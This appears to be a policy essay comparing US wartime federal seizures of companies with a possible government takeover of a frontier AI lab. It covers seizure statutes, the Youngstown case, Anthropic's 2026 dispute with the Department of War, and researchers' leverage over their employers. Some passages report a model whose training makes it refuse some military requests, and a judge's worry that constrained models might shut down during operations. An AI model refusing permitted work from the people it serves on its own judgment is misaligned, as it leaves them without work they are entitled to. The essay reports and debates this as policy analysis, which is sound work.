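# What wartime federal seizures of companies suggest about a government takeover of a frontier AI lab

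## What a wartime seizure was

Between June 1941 and the end of the Second World War, the United States government took possession of a business or a whole industry more than fifty times. It ran aircraft factories, coal mines, railroads, textile mills, oil refineries and a mail-order house for anywhere from two days to several years. President Franklin Roosevelt ordered most of these seizures, and his successor, Harry Truman, ordered the rest. In 1952, during the Korean War, Truman tried to seize the steel industry, but the Supreme Court stopped him.

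People who work on AI policy now ask what a comparable seizure would do to a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These labs own little that resembles a factory, and their value lies mostly in their staff, their access to computing power and their trained models.

The question is most pressing for the lab's alignment work and its safety culture. Alignment work is the research and engineering meant to make AI models act as intended and to detect when they do not. It includes training methods, tests for deceptive or dangerous behavior, and monitoring of models in use. Safety culture is the habits, authority and shared expectations that lead staff to report, investigate and act on hazards. In a strong safety culture, an engineer who finds a fault the day before a launch can delay the launch without fearing for her job.

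### Seizure, nationalization and vesting

In a seizure, the government takes possession of a firm's plant or business and operates it, usually temporarily, while the owners keep title. Nationalization means lasting government ownership. In the steel case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), U.S. Supreme Court Justice William Douglas wrote that only a permanent taking would nationalize an industry, but that the government owes compensation even if it stays just a week. "Takeover" covers any arrangement in which the government directs a firm's operations.

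Vesting did change ownership. Under the Trading with the Enemy Act, the government transferred enemy-owned property, including shares in American companies, to an official called the Alien Property Custodian. A vested company could keep doing business under its own name, with the Custodian as shareholder.

### The statutes

The wartime power began with section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act, the law that created the 1940 draft (U.S. Congress, 1940). It let the president, through the War or Navy Department, place compulsory orders with any firm able to make what the forces needed. These orders took precedence over all the firm's other business. If a manufacturer refused to give an order precedence, to make the kind, quantity or quality of goods specified, or to sell at a price the department thought reasonable, the president could immediately take possession of the plant and have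 the Army or Navy make the goods there. The people responsible for the refusal faced up to three years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. Owners were entitled to "fair and just" compensation. State and federal laws on employees' health and safety continued to apply inside the plant. That clause would preserve fewer safeguards at a frontier lab than it did at a factory, because alignment work rests largely on company practice rather than law.

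Section 9 dealt with uncooperative manufacturers and did not mention strikes. Roosevelt seized strike-bound plants anyway, and the legal basis for those early seizures is still arguable. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman, 1959), the Army's official history of wartime labor, places the authority for the 1941 seizures in the 1940 act. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who reviewed the executive orders for the steel case, found that the orders in the 1941 labor disputes cited the firms' government contracts and the government's ownership of machinery, materials or unfinished ships on the site, but no statute. He thought existing law authorized three of Roosevelt's twelve seizures before the summer of 1943.

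Congress supplied the missing authority on June 25, 1943, when it passed the War Labor Disputes Act, or Smith-Connally Act, over Roosevelt's veto. The act (U.S. Congress, 1943) extended the seizure power to any plant, mine or facility that could produce something required for the war effort or useful to it. The president first had to investigate, then find and proclaim that a strike or other labor disturbance had interrupted operations, that the interruption would unduly impede or delay the war effort, and that seizure was necessary to keep the place running. He could assign the job to any department. The government had to return the property as soon as practicable, and no later than sixty days after the plant regained its earlier productive efficiency.

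The act also froze working terms at a seized plant unless the National War Labor Board, which decided labor disputes, approved a change. It made instigating, directing or funding a strike or slowdown there a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. But Congress added that nobody broke this rule merely by ceasing work or refusing to accept employment, so the government could not use the act to make an individual machinist stay. That limit would matter much more at a company whose value lies in its employees.

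Presidents read the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 broadly. The statute refers to an interruption, but the order to seize the Ken-Rad radio-tube company was based on a "threatened interruption", according to *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau* (1944), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky. Other laws covered special cases, such as a 1916 act for railroads and other transport and a 1920 act for licensed power projects. The 1943 act's seizure powers lapsed at the end of 1946. The next year Congress considered and rejected a new general power to seize plants in emergencies, and that rejection weighed heavily against Truman when he seized the steel mills without statutory authority.

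### How many, by whom and for how long

The fullest list of seizures comes from Justice Frankfurter's opinion in the Supreme Court's steel case. Its two appendices summarize the seizure statutes and list presidential seizures since the Civil War. Counting his entries gives these totals.

| Period | Labor disputes | Other causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 1941 to Pearl Harbor | 3 | 1 |
| Pearl Harbor to June 25, 1943 | 5 | 3 |
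| June 25, 1943 to V-J Day | 43 | 4 |
| V-J Day to end of 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1948 to 1950 | 3 | 0 |

The total of 51 wartime labor seizures agrees with the "more than four dozen" that the consulting firm WestExec gives. Counting orders, companies or plants instead of entries would produce a different total, as would leaving out transport or stopping at V-J Day. An entry can cover one machine shop or the nation's railroads, and one postwar entry covers half the country's oil-refining capacity. Montgomery Ward, the mail-order company, appears three times. The seizure of anthracite mines in August 1944 counts once, though Roosevelt extended it with six further orders.

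The median wartime labor seizure lasted about three months, according to the dates in Frankfurter's table. Roughly a quarter ended within about a month, and another quarter lasted more than six months. The government held a group of machine shops in Toledo for two days and a small Midwestern railroad for three and a half years. Many of the longer seizures ended in late August or September 1945 because the war had ended.

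The sixty-day rule did not keep seizures to two months. The government held Hughes Tool in Houston for almost a year, even though Frankfurter records no stoppage there and production therefore had nothing to recover from. He also notes that the union-membership terms the government imposed applied only "during period of seizure", which suggests that the company never accepted them and that the government would not leave until the war was over.

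Frankfurter's table does not list the department that carried out each labor seizure, so it can't be used to count seizures by agency. The orders and the Army history identify some of the departments. The War Department took over factories of all kinds, including a plywood company in Oregon (Truman Library's *Executive Order 9593*). The Navy took over several of its own suppliers, and one order from Roosevelt gave it a list of companies. The Interior Department had the coal mines. The Commerce Department handled Montgomery Ward in the spring of 1944, with what Fairchild and Grossman call "less than complete success", and Roosevelt gave the company to the Army when trouble returned that December. The Army had argued that a mail-order business was not a military concern, but it lost the argument because nobody believed that another department could do the job.

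### Why the government stepped in

Most wartime seizures followed a strike, though not always over pay. Some workers walked out over bad housing or because two unions claimed the same jobs. In Baltimore and Philadelphia, they walked out because the War Labor Board had ruled against racial segregation. After a strike, the government wanted the plant running again under the same managers and usually had no complaint about how they ran it.

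In a smaller group of seizures, the workers were on the job and management refused to comply. The dispute was typically over "maintenance of membership", a rule that workers who belonged to the union had to remain in it for the length of the contract. When a company rejected a War Labor Board order on such an issue, the board could not enforce it, so the government seized the company instead. Ten of the 51 labor entries in Frankfurter's table show no stoppage, and in nine of those ten the board had set the disputed terms. This count is only a rough measure of management defiance, because some companies that defied the board also had strikes. The sources also conflict on Montgomery Ward in Chicago, where Frankfurter shows no stoppage but Fairchild and Grossman report one.

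Most of the seized businesses were essential to the war, which is how the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front* describes them, but by late 1943 the government was also seizing firms to protect the board's authority. For example, the Army took tanneries in and around Salem, Massachusetts, that were processing leather for pocketbooks. John Ohly, a War Department labor official, wrote in a memo at the time that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such". It wanted to keep strikes from succeeding and to uphold the board's orders.

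Labor had little or nothing to do with the remaining eight wartime cases. Frankfurter attributes five of them to inefficient management, late deliveries, excessive costs or unacceptable quality. Those five were the aircraft maker Brewster, a bearings company, a shipyard, York Safe & Lock, and a Remington Rand plant that made bombsight parts. An explosives company had made payments to procurement officers that Frankfurter presumed were bribes. Lord Manufacturing refused the Navy's price. The eighth case was a dam project belonging to the state of Oklahoma, which had defaulted on its federal loan. These seizures tended to last much longer than the labor ones, with a median of about a year.

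These eight seizures are probably more relevant to an AI lab than the other 51. A president would take over a frontier lab because he distrusted the judgment of the people in charge or wanted the product on terms they had refused, and those were the complaints against Brewster and Lord. The cases of management defiance are the next most relevant, since there too a company's leadership opposed a government ruling. The strike seizures are the most numerous and the best documented, but they resemble the AI case least, because a president would be unlikely to take over a lab to end a strike.

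Enemy-owned firms are a separate group that Frankfurter's table leaves out. The government could take them even if they had done nothing wrong, because the reason for taking them was the owner's nationality. No owner was waiting to get the business back, so the government could keep control for as long as it liked. Several of these firms made chemicals or drugs and depended on research, which was true of few of the seized plants.

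### From dispute to hand-back

A typical case began with a labor dispute that federal mediators could not settle. The dispute then went to the War Labor Board, which held hearings and issued an order. If one side refused to comply, the board certified the dispute to the president, in effect reporting that it could do nothing more. Seizure could follow quickly. At the S. A. Woods machine company in Boston, the board certified the case on August 18, 1942, and Roosevelt signed the seizure order the next day.

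The order was short and soon became standardized. It stated the president's findings and named the department that would take possession, which could act through any persons or organizations it chose. In a typical order, Roosevelt also told the Secretary of War to let existing managers continue as far as the aims of the seizure allowed, and authorized him to protect the plant and its workers.

An officer then went to the plant, posted the order and took possession in the government's name. The order to seize Air Associates, an aircraft-parts maker in New Jersey, came on October 30, 1941, within hours of the War Department's request, and an Air Forces colonel was in charge the next morning. The officer usually began by asking the company to serve as operating agent, running its own plant day to day on the government's behalf. According to Fairchild and Grossman, the company agreed in most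 cases. If it refused, the department could replace the managers, run the plant itself or bring in another firm.

The last step was withdrawal, and Fairchild and Grossman summarize the War Department's checklist for it. A labor officer was supposed to clear up pending grievances, hand over union dues, press both sides to sign a contract and warn the union's leaders before the Army left. The hand-back was supposed to come at the end of a shift if government money had been paying for operations, and in the middle of one if the company's money had.

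The Army did not always wait for a settlement before leaving. It left the Salem tanneries before the board made its final decision, and it was ready to leave Air Associates with or without a labor contract. It saw most seizures as a distraction from the war and wanted to end them. A government that had taken over a frontier lab might want to keep it, so the short median stay is weak evidence about how long such a takeover would last.

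### What the records were written to show

Nearly everything above comes from people interested in labor relations or presidential power. Frankfurter compiled his table to find out whether earlier presidents had claimed the authority Truman claimed. For each labor dispute, he noted the dates, the law cited, the length of the stoppage, the changes in working conditions and any lawsuit. For the eight other cases, he noted the reason for the seizure and, usually in a single line, who ran the place afterward. He drew on War Labor Board reports, *New York Times* stories and an unpublished dissertation on labor disputes.

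Fairchild and Grossman wrote from the perspective of the Under Secretary of War's office and the Army's industrial personnel staff. In the preface, they describe their book as an account "not so much of operations as of relationships, policies, and interests". For the seizures, they relied heavily on a long study by John Ohly, who also wrote the tannery memo. The Army eventually published the study as *Industrialists in Olive Drab* (1999). Ohly's inside knowledge makes the study valuable, but he was an official describing the work of his own department.

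These men wanted to know whether the workers came back, whether goods left the plant and whether the union got its contract. They had little reason to ask about engineers or research, which their accounts mention mostly in passing. Evidence on technical staff has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from the few seized or vested firms whose products depended on difficult technical work.

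## The view that Washington would take control without taking ownership

Washington stopped short of owning the companies it seized in wartime, and a common view in AI policy is that it would go even less far toward owning a frontier lab. On this view, officials want to see a model before its release, decide who may use it, keep it from China and be sure of access in a war. They can get each of these kinds of control through rules, contracts or threats, without running the company.

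Researchers on AI governance began calling this process "soft nationalization" in 2024. They were responding to a prediction that the government would bring the leading labs into a new Manhattan Project. They thought this unlikely because American officials tend to trust private competition, because labs such as Google's are tied into the rest of a trillion-dollar company, and because shareholders would fight a buyout in court. They also doubted that ownership would add much, since the government had many other means of control, from reporting rules and customer vetting to limits on where staff could work next. They expected it to use more of these as its security worries grew, and to buy a lab outright only as a last resort.

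The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) makes a similar argument, with two more years of events to draw on. It predicts that the government will move in stages. First the government learns what the labs are doing, through mandatory reports, model tests and disclosure of large computing clusters. Then it requires permission for some activities, such as deploying a risky model or releasing its weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. Later it brings the labs into its own operations by having them do classified development work and by gaining a say in how they use their capacity. Nationalization becomes a serious option only if these measures fall short or a crisis occurs.

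The first stage is well under way. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets the president give government orders priority and steer industrial supply, to make developers report safety-test results and large computing clusters. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but his own order in June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day channel for giving the government access to new models before release. Trump's order rejected licensing, but several AI executives reportedly concluded that the government now expected early access.

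The government has also intervened in a release decision. In mid-2026 it ordered a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted officials. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify the restriction. Nobody had settled who should decide such a disagreement, and according to the Cairo Review article, that gap will lead to demands for more government authority. But the government got its restriction without buying shares or replacing managers, as the partial-control view predicts.

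### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

The most serious conflict so far began with a contract term. The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see what the military asked Claude to do.

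In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate AI. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into every AI contract the department signed.

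Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26.

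The government chose to exclude Anthropic. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic under two laws, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. His department still wanted to use Claude for a while. Hegseth said Anthropic would keep providing services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. On March 4, the day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

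Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Congress had assigned challenges under the 2018 law to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures in late March, and the Justice Department appealed within days, according to Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026). On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, given it no proper chance to respond and stretched a law aimed at saboteurs. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

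The government's defenders think Lin missed the practical problem. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to that concern, and on September 25 it upheld the designation under the 2018 law, 2–1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as worrying that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

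Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas's opinion at length. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic argued that it had no back door or kill switch in Claude. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". By that reasoning, alignment training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests can count against the developer. A lab that wanted to keep military customers might start clearing its training choices with officials, even though the government had not taken it over.

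Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and being labeled a national security threat. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The petition was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably take the case.

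As of early December 2026, the department can keep Claude out of its information systems and stop contractors from building it into them. Lin's ruling prevents the department from imposing a total ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

The episode supports the partial-control view of what officials want. Hegseth demanded a change in the terms of use, and nothing in Lin's account suggests that he wanted to own or manage the company. The episode is weaker evidence that partial methods work, because Anthropic kept its two restrictions, the department gave up a model whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite", and other agencies continued to work with the company on its newer Mythos model.

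### What the law lets the government order

Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the dispute never tested what the Act lets the government require of an AI company. Section 101 (50 U.S.C. § 4511) lets the president require a firm to accept government orders and fill them ahead of all others. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. Willful refusal is punishable by up to a year in prison. But the Act does not let him take possession of the firm, and its priority power expressly excludes employment contracts.

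Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, but it was in use in October 2026. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries under the Act, and Jeyaretnam (2026), in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, reported another use later that month. Both were funding measures, but the funding and priority powers expire under the same clause. Administrations have also interpreted the Act's idea of national defense broadly. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that administrations of both parties have turned a law for wartime mobilization into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries.

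A lab could still resist a priority order. Under the Commerce Department's rules (15 C.F.R. § 700.13), a supplier may turn down a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. It may also turn down an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term of sale, and a lab that had never sold its weights could cite the second exception. Both exceptions are regulations, though, so the administration could rewrite them.

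An order for a model retrained to drop certain refusals would be a harder case. The lab would say it had never offered such a product, and the government would reply that the Act covers anyone capable of doing the work.

Two other statutes do let the government take possession of a plant, and both resemble section 9 of the 1940 draft law. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 (50 U.S.C. § 3816) covers government orders for articles and materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program. If a company refuses such an order or fails to fill it properly, the president may take over and operate its plant, mine or other facility. A parallel provision in title 10, the armed forces code (long numbered section 2538), applies only in wartime or when war is imminent, and covers plants that can make arms or other necessary supplies. Both statutes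 require the government to pay compensation.

Neither statute mentions software, so the government would have to persuade a court that a lab is a plant and a model is an article or a supply. Both allow seizure only after a company refuses an order or fails to fill one. A president who thought a lab reckless but had ordered nothing from it would have no grounds for seizure, though he could place an order that he expected the lab to refuse. A lab's weights are often stored in data centers that belong to another company, so seizing the lab's own offices might not give the government control of the weights.

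Title II of the Defense Production Act once gave the president a broader power, to requisition equipment, supplies and materials needed for defense. That title lapsed in 1953, and Congress repealed it in 2009.

| Power | Could it reach model weights? | Staff? | Training decisions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priority orders | Doubtful; access to a model is an easier case than a copy of it | No | Arguably, if an order specified how the model must behave |
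| Allocation | No | No | Indirectly, by steering chips and data-center capacity |
| Possession of a plant | Perhaps, if the weights count as part of the facility | It could direct those who stayed but not stop them from leaving | Yes, while the government operated the lab |
| Requisition (lapsed) | Probably, if Congress revived it to cover digital property | No | No |

### *Youngstown* and an order to seize a lab

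A president might rely on his constitutional authority instead of these statutes. Truman did so on April 8, 1952, when he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills just before a strike. Truman argued that the troops in Korea needed steel. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government.

The Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three on June 2. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized this one, and the government admitted that it had not met the conditions of the two laws that allowed it to take property, section 18 and the requisition title. Black also wrote that the president's authority as commander in chief did not extend to taking private property to keep labor disputes from stopping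 production.

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories according to what Congress has done. A president has the most power when acting with congressional authorization. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, he is in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on the pressure of events. If he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Jackson placed the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had set procedures for seizing property and Truman had followed none of them.

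An order to seize a frontier lab would have congressional authorization only if it satisfied section 18 or the title 10 provision. Otherwise, the government's lawyers would argue that the order fell in the zone of twilight because Congress had never considered AI labs. The lab's lawyers would answer that Congress had considered seizure repeatedly, had kept two narrow powers and had repealed a broader one. The lab would have the better argument, at least in peacetime.

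Judges might hesitate to block a seizure during a war. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference with military AI during an active conflict. A seizure would harm the company more than losing a customer does, but the government would plead the same urgency.

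Waiting for a court ruling would also hurt a lab more than it hurt the steel companies. Truman's order stood for about eight weeks before the Supreme Court struck it down and the owners got their mills back. In that time, a government could copy a lab's model weights and study its training methods, and a court could not undo that by returning the offices.

*Youngstown* offers little protection against indirect pressure. Anthropic cited it in challenging Trump's instruction that agencies stop using Claude. Judge Lin blocked the instruction on other grounds but rejected this claim because the company had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his authority. A president who wants to change a lab's behavior therefore takes less constitutional risk by threatening its business than by seizing its property. This gives the partial-control view some legal as well as political support.

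### Shares and new laws

In early June 2026 Trump expressed interest in government equity stakes in the leading labs. His administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, which weakens the 2024 argument that American faith in free markets would keep the government out. But a stake does not always bring control. Intel said in August 2025 that the government would own about a tenth of the company, have no board seat and vote with the board on most matters. The government gained some control without a large stake when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel that year. It received a single "golden share", which let it veto some plant closures and transfers of production abroad. At a lab, a golden share with a veto over model releases would affect safety work more than a passive tenth of the stock.

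Members of Congress have proposed controls that would not require the government to own shares, though none of the proposals is law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. That would bring officials close to training decisions while leaving the owners and managers in place.

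A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn goes further, mentioning "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The Cairo Review article treats that phrase as an early sign of contingency planning rather than an immediate plan.

### Whether partial control would stay partial

Critics of the partial-control view object that it treats today's obstacles to a full takeover as fixed. Compensation, lawsuits and faith in markets matter while officials regard AI as an important industry, but if officials came to believe a lab was close to building superintelligence, Congress could authorize a seizure and pay for it. The obstacles would then affect the timing of a full takeover more than its likelihood.

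Partial control could also lead Washington to seek more. The Cairo Review article lists four developments that might push it further: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Earlier stages of control make at least military dependence more likely, and a military that builds its operations around a lab's model will want a guarantee that the lab cannot withdraw it.

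The wartime laws allowed the government to seize firms that defied compulsory orders or War Labor Board rulings, and firms complied partly because they knew this.

Defenders can reply that escalation in the 1940s still stopped short of ownership, and that even the long seizures ended. They also expect officials to become alarmed gradually and to try milder measures as they do. Each measure that works leaves less reason to go further. A government that can already inspect a model, delay its release and count on using it in a war gains little by also taking on the lab's payroll and lawsuits.

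That reply is persuasive as long as several labs have comparable models. Hegseth could exclude Anthropic because, as he told Amodei in February, the department had "many other vendors to choose from". If one lab had a model that the military needed and no rival could match, the government would have to accept the lab's terms or compel the lab to change them. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act would suit that situation better than the one he faced.

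## The view that a takeover would weaken the lab

On this view, a frontier lab depends on a small number of people who do not need their jobs and cannot be ordered to do their best work. If the government forced the lab to change its model, some of them would leave and the rest would be discouraged. The lab would fall behind, so the government might get the change it wanted but lose what made the lab worth controlling.

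The most detailed version of the argument is J. Hallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026). Hallard spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab and wrote the essay after Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Hallard assumes that a determined government will find the legal power it needs and asks what would be lost by using it.

### Hallard's scenario

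The answer is a thought experiment that extends the Anthropic dispute into an invented future. The government first obtains an existing model on its own terms. Within a few months rivals have better models, so the government asks for Anthropic's newest one and gets it without the disputed contract terms. But this model refuses some military requests, and because the refusals come from its training, switching off a separate filter would not remove them. The government demands an equally intelligent version that does not refuse. Anthropic replies that nobody could specify such a model properly, because researchers do not fully understand how alignment training and intelligence affect each other. The government wins a legal fight, and the lab builds the new version.

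Employees don't strike or walk out en masse, but they work fewer late nights, write to each other more formally and spend more time on documents that protect them from blame. The lab delivers the modified model, but takes twice as long as usual. Then three or four important people leave within a month. Hallard expects senior alignment researchers to go first, because the order affects their work most directly, they have strong convictions, and they can afford to give up their shares. The lab has to reorganize its research teams, and whoever takes over fragile systems has to learn how those systems work. This distracts the lab's leaders and slows projects unrelated to the government.

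Next, investors become nervous. Labs have promised to buy billions of dollars' worth of computing power on the assumption that they can keep raising money. If investors think the government might requisition a lab's technology, they value the company less, and it struggles to meet those commitments. The government guarantees them, since a collapse would hurt the big cloud companies too. In return it wants board seats, regular reports and more classified work, and the security clearances for that work create barriers between colleagues. Employees who joined for the money now leave as well. Customers switch to better models, which deprives the lab of data it needs for training. By the time the government has control, the lab is no longer at the frontier.

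The financial steps are the least certain part of this chain. They hold only if the lab still needs private investors, and a government that seized a lab outright could pay for its computing power with public money. The government would still have trouble paying the staff, because researchers at these companies receive much of their pay in shares, and shares in a seized company would be worth whatever its owners eventually recovered.

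The order in which staff leave matters more for safety than where the lab ends up ranking among its competitors. If alignment researchers leave first, the lab could for a time still build powerful models after losing many of the people who test and restrain them. A government that cared mainly about performance might not notice the loss.

### Why the staff have so much power

Hallard's scenario depends on the claim that much of what a lab's researchers learn is tacit knowledge, which they use but have not written down. A steel mill follows a known process, but nobody has a reliable method for building a leading AI model. Researchers make large bets under time pressure, and sometimes an experiment succeeds or a training run disappoints for reasons they cannot immediately explain. A government could copy a lab's code and weights in an afternoon and still not know which parts of the training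 process were likely to fail.

Few people have this knowledge. Fortune (2026) reports that Google paid about $2.7 billion in a 2024 licensing deal that brought back a former researcher, Noam Shazeer. By June 2026 he was leaving again. Such moves are easy in California, where the law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. DeepMind's staff in London have less freedom because English courts enforce reasonable non-compete clauses.

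Hallard says that a surprising fraction of core researchers also have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so they care less about another raise than about the lab's mission, their reputation and the problems they get to work on. Some evidence for this comes from 2025, when Meta offered researchers at rival labs huge pay packages. Amodei, who is not a neutral source on his own company, said that Anthropic lost only two people to Meta even though it refused to change its pay structure, while OpenAI lost "several dozen". His remarks appear in a *Wall Street Journal* report that Low (2026) reposted in *Anthropic's Standoff With Pentagon Has Provided Talent War Advantage*.

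Meta's hiring campaign also supports Hallard's claim that a good team is more than a collection of good researchers, because Meta did not catch up with the leading labs even with its new hires. But OpenAI stayed at the frontier even though, if Amodei's figure is right, it lost far more people than the three or four whose exits start the decline in Hallard's story. A lab can evidently survive many departures when the people who remain still want it to succeed. Hallard's argument therefore depends heavily on the loss of morale, which is harder to observe than resignations.

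### The argument from competition

Adam Thierer's objection to government control is more general and does not depend on the character of AI researchers. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that markets are a way of discovering which ideas work. Companies try different products and methods, customers choose among them, and the failures are as informative as the successes. Under government ownership, officials would decide which firms deserved support and which technical approaches to develop. He applies the argument to equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships" as well as full ownership, and prefers broad taxes or general regulation.

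Thierer's argument is strongest against a takeover of the whole industry. If the government seized one lab, the others would keep experimenting, and the seized lab could copy some of what they found. He also treats slower innovation as simply a loss, which many people inside the labs would dispute. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

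That statement also complicates Hallard's picture of the workforce, because many of the people whom coercion might drive away want the government to do more about AI. Their reaction to a takeover would probably depend on its purpose. An order to strip out a model's refusals would offend alignment researchers, but some of them might stay if the government were delaying a dangerous training run.

### What lab employees have done under pressure

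The most dramatic use of staff power came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned. Although the board had complete legal authority over the company, it could not enforce its decision. Altman returned in less than a week, and most of the board's members left.

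A government would be harder to defeat this way. OpenAI's employees had a rich company ready to hire all of them at once, but Washington could pressure any company that made such an offer to the staff of a seized lab. OpenAI's employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares depended on the company's survival, and they were defending their own chief executive. A takeover that left the existing leaders in place, as most wartime seizures did, might not unite a lab's staff.

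The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War produced a wider but weaker response. Anthropic's employees praised its refusal online (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Staff at rival companies signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse the same demands. The day before Hegseth's deadline, it had just over 200 signatures, while Google's parent company had nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI had perhaps 10,000 (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). The total later reached nearly 900 (Nolan, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, 2026). More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

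OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal anyway, within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Altman later admitted that the rush had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and said he was working with the Pentagon to add to the agreement. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the contract. Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, left for Anthropic and praised its values, but he did not say he left because of the deal.

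Google's case is closer to Hallard's scenario, because the terms reportedly covered changes to the technology itself. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that the company reached the agreement in late April while its researchers were protesting it. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, said Google had accepted that it could not veto uses and had promised to modify its safety filters at the government's request, according to Fortune (2026). Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. His post *Why I left Google DeepMind* (published as turntrout) describes how he organized a petition asking Dean to fight, which more than 250 DeepMind employees signed. Turner hoped that Dean would threaten to quit, and he left DeepMind himself after Google signed.

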